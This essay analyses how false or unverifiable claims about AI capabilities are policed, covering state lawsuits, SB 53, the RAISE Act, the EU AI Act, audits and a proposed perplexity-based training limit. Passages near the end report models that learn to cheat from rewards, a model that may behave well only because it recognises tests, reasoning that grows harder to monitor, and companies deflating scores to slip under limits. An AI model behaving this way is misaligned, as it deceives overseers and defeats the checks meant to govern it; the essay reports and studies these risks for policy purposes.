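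Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. That is easier to prove than securities fraud. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. It would be $100,000 if the court counted ten advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted a million users who saw them.

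Florida's evidence does not closely match the claims it quotes. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the complaint cites invented court cases, bad tax advice and errors in chatbots' answers about the news. These examples are relevant to a general promise of reliability, but not to whether the agent beat people at data science. "Ph.D. level" is also vague enough for OpenAI to call it puffery. Florida's stronger argument is that the advertisements, taken together, led people to trust ChatGPT with their health and money and did not disclose that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT itself displays such a warning.

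The states are seeking limits on AI development as well as money. Arkansas asked its court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Arkansas also asked for a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. In September, Florida asked for a halt to ChatGPT's development while its case proceeds. If a court granted any of these requests, a case about past statements would directly affect the pace of AI development.

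### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most direct rule about what AI developers say. It bars "frontier" developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek the fines, so rivals and investors have no claim under this law.

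The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

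The ban could also apply to a company that deliberately exaggerated a danger, since it is not limited to reassurance. But it might not cover a warning like Anthropic's about Claude Mythos, because the definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and much of the concern was that criminals would direct such a model themselves.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The concern is reasonable, since a company cannot be fined for declining an interview. The law reduces the problem by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models.

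SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use them to check an executive's claim about an unreleased model.

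New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it covers safety rather than which model is best.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers must document their models and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever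 is higher, for violations that include giving the Commission misleading information.

These duties produce evidence about capabilities, but most of it goes to regulators. A European consumer misled by a claim that one model beats another would have to rely on older consumer law. That law lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims, but it permits exaggerations that nobody is meant to take literally.

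### Three claims under these rules

The table applies the rules to three invented statements, assuming that a large US developer makes each one to promote its products or shares.

| Statement | Investors and the SEC | Customers, the FTC and rivals | SB 53, RAISE Act and EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The smartest AI in the world" | Probably puffery | Probably puffery, unless specific comparisons give it a factual meaning | Not covered |
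| "Scores 90% on benchmark X" | Actionable if false or misleading, important to investors, and made knowingly or recklessly | Actionable if false or unsupported and likely to affect buyers | Covered mainly if the test concerns serious risks |
| "Will match any expert by 2028" | Usually protected if the speaker believes it | Hard to challenge, because it describes a future product | Not covered unless it misleads people about catastrophic risk |

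The benchmark score is the easiest of the three to challenge and probably the least influential. A company that reported 90% when the true score was 85% could face a lawsuit, but few investors would change their plans over five points on one test. The forecast could affect what people study, how much a company is worth and how fast its rivals work, but the speaker is not legally liable if they sincerely believe it.

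Protecting honest forecasts makes sense because investors want to know what managers expect, and managers would say little if every wrong prediction led to a lawsuit. But the same protection makes it easy to replace a risky factual claim with a safer prediction. For example, an executive who cannot truthfully say that a model matches experts today can predict that it will in two years.

People harmed by a claim may also have no right to sue. Even if Anthropic's post about COBOL had been false, IBM's shareholders would probably have had no case against Anthropic over that day's fall in IBM's share price. Two federal appeals courts have held, in *Menora v. Frutarom* (2022) and a 2024 case about the carmaker Lucid, that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 only over statements about the company whose shares they traded. IBM itself might have had a false advertising case if it could show it had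 lost business.

A rival laboratory that cut its safety testing because it believed a competitor's boast would also struggle to recover its losses, and members of the public who faced more risk as a result would have no legal claim under any of these rules.

Officials have stronger protection in principle, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material to its work is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But prosecutors need a definite statement to disprove, and Altman's remark to a Senate committee about the American lead over China was too vague.

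## What disclosure rules would make claims checkable without speeding up the race?

A disclosure rule is least likely to speed up the race if it applies only to claims a company chooses to make. An executive who made a factual claim about a model would have to give evidence for it, either to the public or to an independent evaluator who could say whether the claim was accurate. A company that made no claims would not have to reveal how far ahead it was. None of the main commitments AI companies made in 2026 appears to include such a rule.

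### Turning a boast into a checkable claim

Nobody can test the statement "our model leads the world in coding", because it does not identify the model, the test or the rivals. The table shows the statement rewritten with invented details.

| What the claim must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version of Model A saved on 2 March, which goes on sale on 10 March |
| Test and version | CodeTest 2, which has 500 problems |
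| Computing budget | Up to $5 per problem |
| Attempts | One per problem |
| Tools | A command line, but no internet access |
| Comparison models | The public versions of Models B and C, with the same settings |
| Who ran the test and who paid | Model A's developer did both |
| Successes and failures | A solved 412 problems, B solved 398 and C solved 371. A came second to B on two other coding tests |
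| When outsiders can repeat it | From 10 March |

The executive could then say, "Our new model solved 82% of the problems on CodeTest 2. Its closest rival solved 80%, but beat ours on two other coding tests." That is a much less impressive claim than leading the world. Even the lead on CodeTest 2 may be due to chance, because the gap before rounding is 2.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the two models' results are independent. If the company also published which problems each model solved, outsiders could compare the models more precisely.

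An executive can't list all this in an interview, but the company can publish it the same day. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a similar list in *STREAM* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers developers' formal published reports on their models. A similar standard for coding could also cover an executive's posts if each post had to link to a report.

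A forecast cannot come with a test result. It needs a deadline, a probability and a description of what would count as success.

### Fixing the test in advance

A company can fill in most of the table honestly and still mislead people by choosing which test to report. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one compares them on five benchmarks. Ignoring ties, that developer's model has a 97% chance of scoring higher on at least one.

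Preregistration makes this harder. Before running a test, the developer files a dated plan naming the model, the test, the settings and the rival models for comparison, and promises to publish the result whatever it is. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. Filing a plan takes little effort. A developer could still cheat by running the test privately first and registering it only if the model did well. It could also file several plans and later mention only one, though a public registry would expose that.

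Evaluators can prevent developers from rehearsing a test privately by withholding the questions, as ARC Prize and Epoch AI do with some of their problems. But the model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could save the questions during the test. An evaluator could use each question only once, which is expensive, or run the model on its own computers, which would mean asking the developer to hand over the model, its most valuable property. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, and Epoch AI took about a year and a half to address the errors in FrontierMath.

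### Outside evaluators and auditors

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argues that developers should combine their own tests with outside research and independent audits. The developer's staff know the model best, but an outside auditor has less reason to approve it. Shevlane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, suggested that regulators could require a minimum testing period before release. They also advised developers not to make firm promises to investors or customers about release dates, so that they can delay a risky model. By that standard, many of the forecasts executives post on X are unwise even when accurate.

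The usefulness of early access depends on its terms. For example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Anthropic did not let METR assess how the company divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also could not publish Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms.

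But METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Every evaluator should have this right, because readers can then learn when the published evidence is incomplete, while rivals learn almost nothing.

A company can still influence the result by choosing a lenient evaluator, allowing too little time or providing a different checkpoint. If the company also pays the auditor, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). When the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. AI audits are harder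 because there is no agreed equivalent of a pollution reading, but regulators could choose and pay AI auditors the same way.

The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). It describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Those audits would verify claims about safety and security, so claims about coding ability would need an additional rule.

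### Cryptographic proof and public corrections

Cryptography could let a company prove a score without giving anyone its model. The company would publish a short code computed from the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. After an evaluator chose the questions, the company would return the answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate showing that the model with that code produced them. Anyone could check the certificate without learning the parameters. After release, the company could use the same code to prove that customers were getting the model it had tested.

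South and colleagues showed how such a system could work in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The main obstacle is that producing the certificate takes far more computing than running the model. The method also can't show whether the model saw the questions during training, or whether the company tested ten models and reported only the best.

Formal mathematical proofs can be checked without these disclosures, but most claims executives make, such as being better than a rival at coding or close to AGI, have no such proof.

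Forecasts and claims about unreleased models can be checked thoroughly only after the fact. Each company could keep a dated public list of its executives' claims and add the result of each one when it is known. The list would cost little and give listeners a track record for judging the next claim. An outside organization should keep a copy, since companies can quietly edit their own pages, as OpenAI did with its figures for GPT-6 Astra. Corrections tend to reach fewer people than the original claim, so the executive should post them from the same account.

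### What companies have promised so far

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a less friendly summary: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

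Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. So the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Even a strict audit of internal controls would not test an executive's public statements, and at most might show that the company has no procedure for checking them.

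The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is vaguer. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They set no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign. A company could keep outsiders from testing a claim by deciding that testing was not appropriate.

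Amodei's plan would go further because it would be law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading laboratories. Under the plan, the government could also block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

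None of these commitments directly covers what an executive says in public, though Amodei's plan comes closest. An evaluator inside the company could know that a claim about an unreleased model was false, but this would help the public only if the evaluator was free to say so. A law could let these evaluators publish a verdict of "supported", "not supported" or "too vague to test" on a public claim without the company's permission. They would not have to reveal the evidence.

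### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gave the four actual tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

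Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict data, so perplexity is a natural way to track progress. It puts general ability into one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each one until they had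 reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

To start the process, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November had reached 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. At the recent pace, OpenAI would enter that range about two and a half months after the November model and leave it about six weeks later, so a limit would have to come soon to have any effect.

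Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses. The table shows some of both companies' figures, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
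| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty. A model's score on a benchmark is assumed to rise along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting these curves to many benchmarks at once makes it possible to compare models that were never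 tested on the same one. The index inherits the flaws of the benchmarks, and its scores depend on how the tester ran each model. Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the scores may favor Anthropic.

The two companies' losses are not comparable, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Both models give the word the same probability, but the second has the lower perplexity. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, so they would look closer to any shared limit. OpenAI researchers replied that this was easy to correct, for example by measuring loss per character.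 The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, which had almost identical losses but capability scores 22 points apart.

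Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress by about half at most, though Ivanov warns that the leading closed models may behave differently. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning if pretraining were off limits. This weakens the proposal, but some people would still consider half speed a great success.

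Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate the measure. They want high scores on most benchmarks, but under a cap they would want their models to look worse at predicting text. They could make the models look worse by changing the last part of training or the format of the data, and customers would not notice. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produced the letter Z would assign it a probability of zero, so the model's perplexity on normal text would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable.

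Kaplan argues that a company could make its capability score look worse only by selling a worse product or by lying, which auditors might catch. But it could also test the model with poor settings, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone independent needs to run the test for any measure used as a limit.

Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic audited four models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior their developers did not intend. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests and may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite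 concern, because it found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. Evaluators inside the laboratories would check these measures.

Outsiders cannot yet check these numbers. OpenAI ran its own test on private code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company acknowledged using only a small amount of data. An evaluator could improve on this by giving every laboratory the same newly written text, which no model could have seen in training.

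### When proof provokes a rival

Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Anthropic then revealed an internal model 6.9 points ahead of its best product. Both companies wanted to help slow the race, but each gave its rival more precise information about the gap between them. It is too early to know whether either changed its plans as a result.

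A rule requiring evidence would remove many false claims but make the true ones more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals speed up after 50% of unverified claims and 90% of verified ones, and that the rule removes every false claim. If 40 of every 100 claims are true, the rule reduces the number of times rivals speed up from 50 to 36. If 70 are true, it raises the number from 50 to 63. The rule makes no difference to the number when about 56% of claims are true. Rivals would speed up less often than these figures suggest if the rule led some companies with a real lead not to announce it.

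Forcing companies to publish everything would be riskier. In Ding's example, most findings of danger come from advanced laboratories. If the law required every laboratory to publish each danger it found, a laboratory's rival would therefore speed up after every report, which would increase the risk of an accident.

There are three main ways to release evidence:

| | Public at once | Confidential report to an oversight body | Public after a delay |
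|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals learn | The current gap | Nothing, unless the report leaks | An old gap |
| Who can correct a false claim | Anyone | The oversight body, if it may speak publicly | Anyone, but late |
| Main weakness | May provoke pursuit | The public has to trust the body | Investors and customers may already have acted |

The right length for a disclosure delay depends on how quickly rivals catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, so a three-month delay would have hidden most of that lead until it had shrunk. The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, so their developers would have learned about the lead while it still existed, even with the same delay.

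Confidential reporting protects a company's lead better than public disclosure does, but it requires a competent body that the public has reason to trust. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a small budget and has stopped publishing its research. California already receives confidential reports on internal models, but they cover catastrophic risk and outsiders cannot see them. Neither arrangement would help an investor check whether an executive's claim was true.

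The three methods work best together. A company could report its internal results confidentially, and they would stay secret until one of its executives made a public claim about them. The oversight body would then publish a verdict on the claim, and the full results would follow after a delay. Rivals would learn about a lead early only if the company had decided to announce it.

Some details should stay secret for longer because they are dangerous in themselves. Attackers might learn how to exploit an unpatched flaw from a report on a model's hacking ability, and test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. The public usually needs only the score, the number of questions, the settings and the margin of error, so an evaluator can publish those and keep the questions private. Publishing a hash of the questions would make it possible to prove later that nobody had changed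 them. The oversight body should decide what is too dangerous to publish, because a company could use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

Any such law also has to cover the right companies. California and New York define the most advanced models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. A rule about public claims could avoid this problem by applying to any company that says its model is among the best.

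### Would strict rules silence useful warnings?

Any rule that requires proof before a company may speak faces the serious objection that it could delay or prevent disclosure. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, outside reviewers had checked only 198. If the law had required proof of the whole claim first, Anthropic would have had to wait for months while its partners' software remained vulnerable, and a cautious legal department might have decided to say nothing.

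This objection is much weaker against a rule that requires a company to say what it has checked. Anthropic could have announced on the same day that its model had reported thousands of possible flaws, that reviewers had examined 198 of them, and that it was assuming the rest were similar. That would have given defenders the same reason to act while leaving skeptics less to complain about.

Lawmakers could also protect warnings that a company makes in good faith, as California does, and give the company about a month to send the remaining evidence to an evaluator. They should still require the evidence, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by presenting every boast as a warning. The duty should fall on companies and their executives, not on employees or outside researchers, who may see a danger without access to the data that would prove it.

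A harder problem is that executives could avoid making specific claims. They could call a model "magical", predict what it will do next year, or let someone else leak the result. Listeners can learn to ignore vague praise, but leaks are harder to address. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumor, which a rule about executives' statements would not have covered.
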